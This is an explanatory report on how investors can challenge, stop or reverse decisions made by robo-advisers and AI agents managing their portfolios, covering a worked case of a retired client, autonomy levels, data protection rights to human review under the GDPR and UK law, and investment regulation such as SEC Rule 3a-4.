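# Human review of AI-driven investment decisions: how clients can challenge, stop or reverse what an automated portfolio does

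## Automated investment decisions and the ways a client can challenge them

A robo-adviser is a service that uses software to recommend or manage investments, with little or no human contact. The client answers questions online, the software places her in a risk category, and from then on it buys and sells funds for her. Services that also trade usually work under a discretionary mandate, a contract that lets a firm trade for a client without asking each time. Some banks and wealth managers run similar software behind a named adviser, so a client can have an automated portfolio without having signed up to a robo-adviser.

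Each trade in an automated portfolio depends on several earlier decisions. The firm makes some of them for all its clients and others for a single client. The difference matters to a client who wants to object, because staff can reconsider a decision about one client without affecting the others.

### From questionnaire to trade

The chain begins with a questionnaire about the client's age, income, savings, debts, aims, likely reaction to a fall in the market and the date when she will need the money. The firm writes one set of questions and permitted answers for all clients. If the form has no box for a fact, that fact cannot affect anything later in the chain. A plain web form is enough for this stage, though a firm can take some answers from bank data or use a chatbot to ask the questions.

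The software uses the client's answers to work out a risk profile, the score or category that sets how much risk the portfolio takes. Typically, each answer earns points, and the total falls into one of perhaps five or ten bands. Some firms score both tolerance, how the client feels about losses, and capacity, how much she could lose without changing how she lives. They then use the lower score, so a client with a tolerance of 7 and a capacity of 4 gets a 4. The firm sets the same points and band edges for all clients, but the resulting profile is a decision about one person. It is the core of the suitability assessment, the check that an investment or portfolio fits the client's aims, finances and tolerance for loss. Fixed rules can do all of this, but a firm can also train a machine-learning model to estimate tolerance from behaviour, such as whether the client sold during earlier falls.

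Each profile leads to a model portfolio, a target mix of funds. An investment committee usually chooses the mixes, often using an optimiser that searches for the highest expected return at each level of risk. Machine learning can produce the forecasts that the optimiser uses. The committee chooses one mix for everyone in a risk band, and nobody picks funds for a particular client unless she has asked to exclude something.

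Rebalancing means trading to bring a portfolio back to its target mix or to move it to a new one, and the two can produce trades of very different sizes. Suppose a £100,000 portfolio holds its target of 60% in shares, and the software trades when the share weight moves more than five percentage points from target. If shares rise by 25% and bonds stay flat, shares make up £75,000 of £115,000, or 65.2%, and the software sells £6,000 of them to get back to 60%. If prices don't change but the target drops from 60% to 30%, it sells £30,000. The firm sets the five-point tolerance for all clients, while the date and size of the trade depend on the account. When the committee changes a model portfolio, every account in that band may trade on the same day, so a client who objects is challenging a decision made for the whole band.

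In taxable accounts, some services add tax-loss selling, which is more common in the United States than in Britain. The software sells holdings worth less than the client paid, so that she can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys something similar so that the mix of investments hardly changes. The same rule applies to all clients, but the holdings sold depend on what each client paid. The software normally has data only on accounts at the firm, so it may miss a purchase elsewhere that spoils the tax benefit.

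The last step is the trade. Firms often pool the orders of many clients, execute them together and give everyone the same average price. Clients in the pool therefore share the timing and the broker, but the amount traded is specific to each client. Brokers may use machine learning to decide how to split a large order. Correcting a decision before the order goes out costs the client nothing in the market, but undoing it afterwards takes a second trade at a different price.

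An AI agent could run several of these steps together. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as placing trades, under authority given in advance. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) described the prospect of agents that adjust portfolios when markets swing. By October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, believed that agents can already manage investments, according to *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026).

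The kind of technology affects how easily a client can challenge the result. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI may change retail finance by 2030, notes that many older rules-based and task-specific machine-learning systems behaved predictably once in use. Genuine AI agents decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. If a system uses a fixed rule, the firm can rerun the client's answers and see which ones affected her score. Newer models may give different answers to similar questions, and any model can become less reliable as markets and customers change. A firm that cannot reconstruct how its system reached a decision will struggle to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

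### A client who retires

A client holds £100,000 in a taxable account under a discretionary mandate, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. She records in her online profile that she has retired. The system lowers her risk profile without taking her pension into account. On 2 March 2026 it sells £30,000 of her shares, which had cost £22,000, and buys bonds with the proceeds. Her account is now 30% shares and 70% bonds. She objects on 4 March.

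When the target fell, the software measured the gap and traded to close it, as the firm had designed it to do. A reviewer who checks only the order of 2 March would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the risk profile. A monthly pension that doesn't depend on the market adds to the client's capacity for loss (C). If the pension is left out, C is too low, and under the min(T, C) rule that alone can lower the risk profile of a client whose attitude to risk hasn't changed.

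A few lines of fixed rules could do all of this without machine learning, let alone an agent. The facts also don't establish that 60% in shares was right for her. Someone who knew about the pension might restore the old mix, choose something in between, or conclude that the system had reached a sensible answer through a flawed process. The sale also realised a gain of £8,000, the opposite of tax-loss selling, and the final cost to her depends on her tax position and how prices have moved since.

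### Six requests that a client may make

Suppose her message of 4 March reads, "Why have you sold my shares? I want them back." The firm could find at least four requests in those two sentences, and she might make two more once she knows the facts.

| Request | Meaning | Applied to the sale of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of how the decision came about | The firm tells her that recording her retirement lowered her risk profile |
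| Restriction | A standing limit on what the system may do in future | No sale above £10,000 without her consent from now on |
| Client override | An instruction by which the client blocks or changes an automated action without anyone judging whether it was right | The firm buys the shares back because she says so |
| Human review | A fresh look at one automated decision by a person who has the power to change it | Someone reassesses her profile with the pension included, then changes or confirms the result |
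| Formal complaint | An expression of dissatisfaction that the firm handles under a set procedure | The firm investigates and gives her a final answer, which she may be able to take to an outside body |
| Redress | Whatever puts the client back where they would have been without the error, usually money | The firm makes good the loss that the mistaken sale caused |

An accurate explanation can still fail to reveal the mistake. "Your profile changed because you retired" is true, but it does not tell the client that her pension was missing. A useful answer would list the facts that went into the score so that she could spot the gap. The FCA takes a similar view in its published examples of good and bad practice. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary of those examples, says the regulator accepts that firms may be unable to explain a complex system in technical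 detail, but wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, its limits and what they can do if something goes wrong. The regulator also criticises firms that offer technical explanations that customers cannot follow.

An override and a review are easy to confuse because both can put the shares back in the client's account. An override is quicker, and she does not have to prove anything, but it leaves her low risk profile unchanged. Unless the firm also suspends rebalancing or records an exception, the software will compare her 60% in shares with the 30% target and sell again. A review can correct the profile, which also corrects every later trade. With an override, the firm buys the shares back on her instruction without anyone having found an error, so she will probably bear the cost of any price rise since 2 March.

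A restriction applies only to future trades, so adding one now does not reverse the sale on 4 March, although it would have been valuable on 1 March. A client who has had one unpleasant surprise may well want a restriction in addition to the other measures.

A review reopens the decision, whereas a complaint challenges the firm's conduct, which can include the design of the questionnaire, the wording of the notice sent to the client or a refusal to review. A client can request a review and make a complaint at the same time. Whether the law entitles the client to a human reviewer is a separate question from whether the firm offers one.

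Redress may follow from a review or a complaint, but only if a firm is answerable for the decision. In the consumer research for his review, Mills found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Someone who sells her own shares on a chatbot's suggestion has no firm's decision to have reviewed, and according to The Paypers, only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse in such a case. The position is different when a business deploys an agent to act for its users. On 30 October 2026, four British regulators, including the FCA, declared that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, as reported in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

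### Who answers

Job titles vary between firms, but four roles recur, and they carry different powers.

A support agent is normally the first to reply. She can see the account, pass on a message, record a complaint and perhaps pause trading, but she can seldom change a risk profile or place an order. If she reads out the system's stored reason for a decision, the client has received an explanation from a person, which falls well short of a human review.

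An adviser is trained to judge suitability and can ask about the client's pension, reassess their capacity for loss and recommend a different investment profile. Some robo-advisers employ no advisers, or reserve them for clients who pay more. An adviser who can only recommend changes also needs someone else to make them.

The portfolio manager has authority over the investments and can order the shares bought back. In an automated service, she mostly looks after the model portfolios, and if she is responsible for thousands of accounts, she may never have opened a particular client's. She may not be used to assessing one person's circumstances, and the error in this case lies in that assessment.

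A compliance officer checks whether the firm followed its own rules and its regulator's. The officer may oversee complaints and can press the firm to pay compensation or look for other clients with the same problem, but choosing investments is not part of the job.

In the retired client's case, one person may know enough to find the mistake while another has the authority to undo it. A firm can assign a reviewer who has both the knowledge and the authority, or require the adviser and the portfolio manager to decide jointly. Otherwise, her objection can pass through several people without reaching anyone who can both see the problem and fix it.

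### How much the software does alone

Mills sets out five levels of autonomy, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the role left to the human. The last column of the table below applies the scale to an investment account.

| Level and human role | Division of work | Example from Mills | In a portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
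| 1. Operator | AI supports on demand | Summarises product terms | The client asks what a fund holds |
| 2. Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products with the user's input | Client and software try out different mixes |
| 3. Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | The software drafts a new mix and asks about other income |
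| 4. Approver | AI acts, human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | The software prepares the £30,000 sale and waits for consent |
| 5. Observer | AI executes, human monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | The software sells and sends a notice |

The review does not define level 3 precisely. In the executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in the scale itself, the AI leads and the human only guides. Mills does not predict that every service will reach the top level, and he thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous.

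The retired client is at level 5 because she set her terms in advance and learned of the sale afterwards. Yet the software that made the sale may be an old-fashioned set of rules with, in Mills's terms, little real autonomy. The scale therefore measures how much a person has handed over, not how advanced the technology is. At level 3 or 4 she could have mentioned the pension before the trade, but at level 5 she can only object afterwards. Mills links level 5 with deeper problems of consent, accountability and redress.

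The client and the firm can also be at different levels in the same transaction. If a portfolio manager had to approve the sale, the manager would be an approver while the client remained an observer. Mills expects retail firms to sort actions by risk, with more automation for actions that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls for those that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. There is a good case for applying the stronger controls to a sale of 30% of an account prompted by one changed answer.

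As for what firms do today, the best British evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The same article breaks the agents down by what they may do:

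- 80% of firms used agents to support decisions;
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions;
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several types of agent. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Most agents make recommendations while people decide and execute, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Agents that talk to customers are more common. 16% of firms used them for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them or planned to, so the first reply to a client who objects may come from software.

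In the previous survey, firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). The 2026 figures count firms rather than use cases, so comparing the two cannot show a trend.

Very little of the 2026 survey concerns portfolio management. Operations and IT account for about 31% of the reported AI systems, the largest share of any area, and neither DIGIT nor the two legal summaries gives a figure for managing clients' portfolios. The closest figure is that no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. That would include banks' trading desks as well as robo-advisers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the large trading firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*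 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays the Financial Times.

The results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 points out. They are also least informative about the most common case, rebalancing that runs on fixed rules. A firm that rebalances this way could truthfully report that it has no autonomous AI agents, even though its software could sell £30,000 of a client's shares without anyone looking at her account.

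## Working out whether data protection law gives a right to a human reviewer

Data protection law can cover decisions made by software too simple to count as an AI agent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version, the UK GDPR, give people rights over certain decisions that an organisation makes by automated means alone. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that a system needs neither AI nor a complex algorithm to fall within these rules.

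One of these rights is to demand a review by a person, which both laws call human intervention. A client has this right only if the firm's system made a decision about her as an individual, no person was meaningfully involved, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on her. The retired client can probably show that software alone made a decision about her. It is less clear whether lowering her risk profile and selling £30,000 of her shares had a significant enough effect.

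### The wording in the EU and the UK

Article 22(1) of the EU GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as her economic situation or behaviour. Under Article 22(2), a firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

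Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22(1) was a ban or a right that each person had to invoke. The EU's Court of Justice settled the point in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about Germany's major credit bureau. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the court treated the article as a prohibition in principle. A robo-adviser in the EU therefore needs one of the three grounds before its software makes a significant decision alone, even if no client objects. Most robo-advisers would rely on the contract, because the client signed up for automated management. The client could answer that a human manager can do the same job, so automating it is convenient for the firm but not necessary.

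The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which drop the prohibition for most decisions.

| Article | Wording or content | Consequence for an investor |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal effect or "a similarly significant effect" | These are the main tests she has to meet |
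| 22B | Restricts solely automated significant decisions that use special category data, such as health data, and those that rely on a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes | The firm needs extra justification if her health affects the result |
| 22C | The firm must give her information about the decision and enable her to make representations, "obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" and contest the decision | This is the source of her right to a human reviewer. The controller is the organisation responsible for using her data, here the firm |
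| 22D | Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and on the safeguards | A future government could settle by regulation whether portfolio changes count |

The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). They govern the retired client's case because her firm sold her shares on 2 March.

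The ICO says the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A British investor could once argue that an automated decision was unlawful from the start because the firm had no contractual need, legal authority or explicit consent to let software decide. She can no longer object on that ground alone, but she can still make the firm have a person review the decision afterwards. Robo-adviser clients have probably lost little in practice, because their firms already had a contract to rely on and could ask for consent when they signed up.

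The rules are stricter for health data. Suppose the client had said she retired because of a heart condition, and the software used that to shorten her investment horizon. Under Article 22B, the firm could let the software decide alone if she had explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Otherwise, the decision would have to be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the firm would also need a ground of substantial public interest. If the firm could not meet either set of conditions, it would have to involve a person before acting.

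### Decisions about an individual

Data protection law protects living people. The definition of profiling that the ICO quotes from the UK GDPR refers to "a natural person", which excludes companies. A company or trust that invests through a robo-adviser has no right to human intervention under these articles, even if the same software sells the same fund for a client who does. If the firm scores a named trust beneficiary's age and income, it is using her personal data and she may have other data rights, but the portfolio it changes belongs to the trust.

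For individuals, the difficulty is the word "decision", which neither law defines. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets it broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens or engage someone's rights. It excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's software that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. A lettings platform does make a decision when it analyses an applicant's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour and then refuses her a lease.

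A risk profile resembles the lettings example because, although the points table may be fixed, the result is a judgement about how much risk a particular client should take. Routine rebalancing is closer to the payment cards. The software compares the share weight with the target and its five-point tolerance, and evaluates only what the client holds.

EU authorities have been less willing to exclude simple rules from Article 22. Mike cites a 2019 decision in which the Finnish data protection ombudsman applied the article to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically rejected credit applicants based on an age threshold. In 2021 the Italian authority held that a system used by Foodinho, a food delivery company, made decisions alone once it was running, even though employees had set its parameters by hand. An EU client can use both cases to argue that hard-coded trading rules also count as automated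 decision-making.

The ICO also accepts that designing a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the payment-card example, where the system makes no decision because a human wrote its rules beforehand. The two positions are consistent only if the test is whether the rule evaluates the person. On that reading, Svea Ekonomi's age limit counts as a decision because it used age as a proxy for solvency, while a five-point tolerance band does not count as one.

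*SCHUFA* also helps to identify which step in an automated process counts as the decision. The bureau produced a credit score, which a lender then used to decide whether to grant a loan. According to Mike, the court held that generating the score could itself be an automated decision if it significantly shaped the lender's decision. Otherwise, organisations could escape the rules by splitting a process into stages. A risk profile plays much the same role in a portfolio as a credit score does in a loan, because it determines the target mix and therefore the trades. The retired client therefore has reason to ask for human intervention on the new profile as well as on the sale. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but need not follow it, because the ruling came after the UK stopped being bound by new judgments of the EU court.

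### Meaningful human involvement

Under data protection law, a decision is solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, which means that no person took a real part in making it. In its draft, the ICO expects a competent person with authority to change the outcome to consider it before the firm applies it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because nobody is involved in the unchecked decisions. Typing in the data does not count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO considers that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement, so promising review on request does not exempt a firm from the rules.

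Several people at an investment firm may seem to have been involved in the sale of 2 March. The investment committee chose the 30% target, but it did so for everyone in the band. An adviser named on the account may have received a notice after the trade, too late to affect it. A portfolio manager who approves a list of 3,000 trades with one click each morning is harder to classify, because he acts before the trades and can stop them. Evidence would be needed to show whether he considered the client's case.

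The Amsterdam courts examined evidence of this sort in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It said that software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree on deactivation. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation and found that the human involvement was meaningful, as described in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

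On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber could not show that its reviews were much more than symbolic, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). The review team worked in Kraków and had never spoken to the drivers, and there were no examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The drivers were seeking information about the decisions, and the finding that these were automated widened what Uber had to disclose. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* records that the court upheld the claims of three of the four drivers and found too little evidence for the other. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests across its three rulings on Uber and Ola that day. Uber's failure to comply led to €584,000 in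 penalty payments that October, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Uber described a procedure in which two trained people had to agree, which sounds better than many firms would manage. It failed on appeal because Uber could not prove that it worked that way. Mike agrees with the legal scholar Claudio Sarra that the organisation must prove that someone specifically and materially intervened in the individual case. An investment firm that wants to rely on its portfolio manager's approval would need records of what the manager looked at and how often they changed or stopped a trade. The ICO also asks firms to record how a human was involved.

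Two 2021 decisions by data protection authorities, both discussed by Mike, suggest when a decision may count as automated even though a human makes the final call. The Portuguese authority considered software that scored exam students for likely cheating but left the verdict to their professors. The professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores, and the authority expected them simply to confirm the results. The Spanish authority accepted that CaixaBank employees used independent judgement when they set credit terms with the help of customer profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. It still fined CaixaBank €6 million for transparency failings and invalid consent. An adviser who receives a risk score of 4 and has no criteria for departing from it is in much the same position as the Portuguese professors.

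The test would give the retired client no right to human intervention under Article 22C if an adviser had carefully considered her new profile before the sale but overlooked her pension. This is odd, because the mistake and the trade would be the same, but a human would already have been involved. She would have to rely on a contractual promise of review, a complaint or the suitability rules.

### The dispute over "similarly significant"

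A legal effect is one that changes a person's legal status or rights. The ICO gives examples such as a refused visa, a tax liability or a fine. On a literal reading, every sale of shares qualifies, since the client no longer owns them. The retired client's sale also realised a gain of £8,000, on which she may owe tax. The firm would reply that it traded as her agent, under powers she had given it, and that the test would be useless if every £40 sale from a fund holding met it. That reply is persuasive for small trades, so most arguments are likely to be about whether the effect was similarly significant.

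Her best evidence is the ICO's own list of factors for judging significance, which includes the effect on a person's financial circumstances. The ICO also says that an automated freeze on a bank account can be significant. Context matters too, since moving £30,000 out of shares may hardly affect a client with £2 million elsewhere but may change what a retired person can expect to live on. If a firm cannot confidently tell which clients will be significantly affected, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them. The law firm Slaughter and May observes that the ICO's broad list and new examples appear to bring more kinds of decision and more sectors within the rules.

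She can also point to cumulative effects, since Mike argues that a series of small automated steps can together cross the threshold. He says a driver who isn't offered a particular ride loses an opportunity but keeps the same standing, whereas flagging, penalising or reclassifying someone affects later decisions about them. A risk profile counts as reclassification because every later trade depends on it. But Mike also requires that the result be hard for the person to reverse, and a client who can retake the questionnaire in ten minutes can probably reverse it easily.

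The firm has good arguments too. A trade at the market price exchanges one asset for another of equal value, less costs, so the client was about as rich on the evening of 2 March as she had been that morning. Whether the sale hurt her depends on later prices, which could have moved either way. She chose automated management, can tell the firm to buy the shares back, and can move her money elsewhere. The ICO's financial examples mostly concern loss of access, such as refused credit, a frozen account or denied insurance, and a more cautious portfolio doesn't deny her access to anything.

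The firm might also cite the Amsterdam district court, which held in 2021 that temporary suspensions and the allocation of individual rides fell short of the threshold because their effects were reversible or short-lived. The 2023 appeals weakened that argument. The appeals court found that several decisions met the test, including assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. Mike's contrast between rides and penalties relies on the 2021 judgments, so it may need revising.

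In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, shows that the finding covered temporary as well as permanent deactivation. A driver with a blocked account could not earn, so the effect was significant even if the account might later be restored. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed.

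The comparison is limited because an investor with too few shares has not lost her livelihood. The rulings that Mike discusses concern areas such as credit, gig work, exams and public services. Neither they nor the worked examples in the ICO's draft cover managed portfolios, so any answer for an investor is an argument by analogy. A new risk profile is probably significant when it redirects a large part of the savings someone lives on, while an ordinary trim back to target probably is not. In cases between these two, a firm could win or lose, and offering the review would often be cheaper than arguing about the threshold.

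### What the client receives

Article 22C entitles the client to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, but may reasonably conclude that the software was right. The article does not require the reviewer to change the decision or the firm to compensate the client.

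In practice, clients need information about an automated decision before they can challenge it. Slaughter and May notes that the ICO requires firms to explain the actual outcome in the individual case, beyond what their privacy notice already contains. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the logic behind an automated assessment, even where the company claims its method is a trade secret. A court or supervisory authority must then balance the secret against the person's rights. Mike stresses that this information is meant to let people use their rights to intervention and challenge.

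He also describes how the Swedish authority fined Klarna, a bank, in March 2022 for listing the types of data it used in credit decisions without explaining which circumstances would lead to refusal. By that standard, the retired client's firm would have to tell her that her capacity score fell because her recorded income had dropped to zero, rather than just list the data it uses.

Many people never ask for human intervention, and in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to it, according to PPC Land.

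### The tests applied to five decisions

The table assumes that the client is an individual and that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision before the firm acted. A forced sale here is one the firm makes against the client's wishes, for example because she borrowed against her portfolio and its value has dropped below an agreed limit.

| Decision | A decision about her? | A significant effect? | Case for human intervention |
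|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of an account | Yes, if software assessed her. Doubtful if the firm simply turns away all non-residents | Arguable by analogy with refused credit, though she can apply elsewhere | Fairly good |
| Risk profile | Yes | Likely if it governs much of her savings | Good |
| Change of allocation | Yes, if it follows from her profile. Doubtful if the committee changed the mix for her whole band | Depends on the amount and how far she relies on it | Good after a new profile, weak after a committee's change |
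| Routine rebalancing trade | Doubtful in the UK, more arguable in the EU | Seldom | Weak |
| Forced sale | Yes, if software assessed her or chose what to sell. Doubtful if the contract fixes every step | Usually | Good if the software had a choice to make |

Whether a change of allocation is an automated decision depends on what caused it. If the committee cuts shares from 60% to 50% for everyone in a band, people made that choice and the software only carries it out. A client in that band may see her account change as much as the retired client's did, but there is little for a reviewer to examine under Article 22C except the profile that placed her in the band.

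The gap between the harm to a client and her right to a human reviewer is widest in forced sales. She loses assets she wanted to keep, possibly at the bottom of a falling market, and she cannot cancel the instruction. But if her loan agreement requires a sale whenever the debt exceeds 70% of the portfolio's value, the firm can argue that its software applied an agreed rule, as the shop's software did with the payment cards. She has a stronger case for human review if a model estimated her likelihood of repaying or decided which holdings to sell. An EU client could use the Svea Ekonomi and Foodinho decisions to contest even the fixed rule.

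Whether human review can help depends on the reason for the decision. An applicant refused an account because a system judged her finances or behaviour can ask for a person to look again. But if the firm refused her because its policy is to serve only UK residents, a reviewer would have nothing to reconsider unless the software got her address wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act appears to do little to give investors a right to a human reviewer. The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness or set a credit score. Another point covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The annex does not mention choosing or managing investments.

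Because the list is closed, a client cannot bring a portfolio system within it by showing that the system is dangerous in practice. Mike reports the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that the fixed categories leave little room for a real assessment of risk. Mistakenly selling some of a retired person's shares could cost her more than refusing her a store card, but only the system that decides on store cards would be on the list. If an investment firm also lends against portfolios, its credit scoring could fall under point 5(b) while its portfolio software stayed off the list.

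Article 86 of the Act gives a person a right to an explanation when someone uses a listed high-risk system to take a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right depends on Annex III, so an ordinary portfolio decision falls outside Article 86 too. Even where it applies, Article 86 doesn't provide a human reviewer. Mike reports Sarra's concern about how the two laws interact. The AI Act requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems, and if that oversight is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated under the GDPR. A loan applicant could then lose the right to human intervention and keep only the narrower right to an explanation, while an investor in the same position would have neither right.

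### Quebec and California

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law is simpler. It applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing, with no threshold of significance. The business must tell the person that the decision was automated. On request, it must disclose the information it used and the main factors behind the result. It must also let the person present observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision. The section contains no exemption for finance. A Quebec client could therefore avoid arguing over whether a decision's effect is "similarly significant", though a single human step in the process might take the decision outside the section.

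California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules give people a right to opt out of such decisions, with exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Investors gain little from this because the rules define financial services as credit, payments, deposit accounts and similar services, without listing portfolio management. The underlying statute also exempts personal information that firms handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law for financial institutions, including investment advisers.

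### Guidance and amendments in progress

Much of the British analysis depends on the ICO's interpretation, which comes from a draft of 31 March 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. It planned to issue the final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). Anyone relying on the payment-card or credit-limit examples should check that they are still in the final text.

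A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making will carry more weight than ordinary guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The Information Commissioner has had a duty to prepare the code since 12 May 2026, and Mondaq expects it to take effect no earlier than 2027. The ICO has also asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November 2026 and will use the responses in the code, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). The code would be a natural place to settle how the tests apply when an agent monitors an account continuously and adjusts it in many small steps.

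In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. According to PPC Land, the new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. That would defeat the client's argument that automation isn't necessary for a robo-adviser's contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that a firm could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it, which is always true of a robo-adviser.

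Member states were sceptical at first. An early draft of their position would have deleted the change to Article 22, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a February 2026 report on the German news site netzpolitik. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its formal negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026), and that position may differ from the early draft. Talks with the European Parliament begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two bodies adopt a new text, a robo-adviser in the EU still needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before its software can take a significant decision alone.

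## What investment regulators require of firms that automate portfolios

Under investment regulation, a firm that manages a client's money owes her a suitable portfolio whether or not software acted alone and whether or not the effect on her was significant. The retired client can therefore object that the firm ignored her pension even if an adviser took part in the decision, although that involvement would defeat her claim under Article 22C. But investment rules rarely require anyone to reconsider a particular trade, such as the sale of 2 March. They mostly hold the firm responsible for what its software does, and some also require it to keep a knowledgeable person available to clients.

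### Why American robo-advisers rely on Rule 3a-4

The American rule that gives clients access to a person arose from a problem with fund registration. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a business that pools investors' money to invest in securities generally has to register as an investment company, as mutual funds do. Each client of a robo-adviser owns the assets in her own account, so the money isn't pooled. But when thousands of accounts in one risk band hold the same funds in the same proportions, together they look much like a fund.

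In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 3a-4 for programmes that manage many clients' accounts alike. *Status of Investment Advisory Programs under the Investment Company Act of 1940*, the release that accompanied the rule, explains that such a programme may meet the Act's definition of an investment company. A robo-adviser that met it would need much of what a mutual fund needs, including a prospectus and a board of directors. Rule 3a-4 is a safe harbour, meaning that a firm which meets all its conditions can be sure it is not an investment company. A firm that misses one isn't automatically an investment company, but it can no longer be sure.

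The conditions are meant to ensure that each client gets individual treatment. Under *Status of investment advisory programs*, the rule as published in the US government's online eCFR, the firm must manage each account according to the client's finances and objectives. It must ask her at least once a year whether anything has changed, and remind her in writing every quarter that she can report changes. She must also be able to withdraw her securities, impose reasonable restrictions on how her account is managed, and consult knowledgeable staff.

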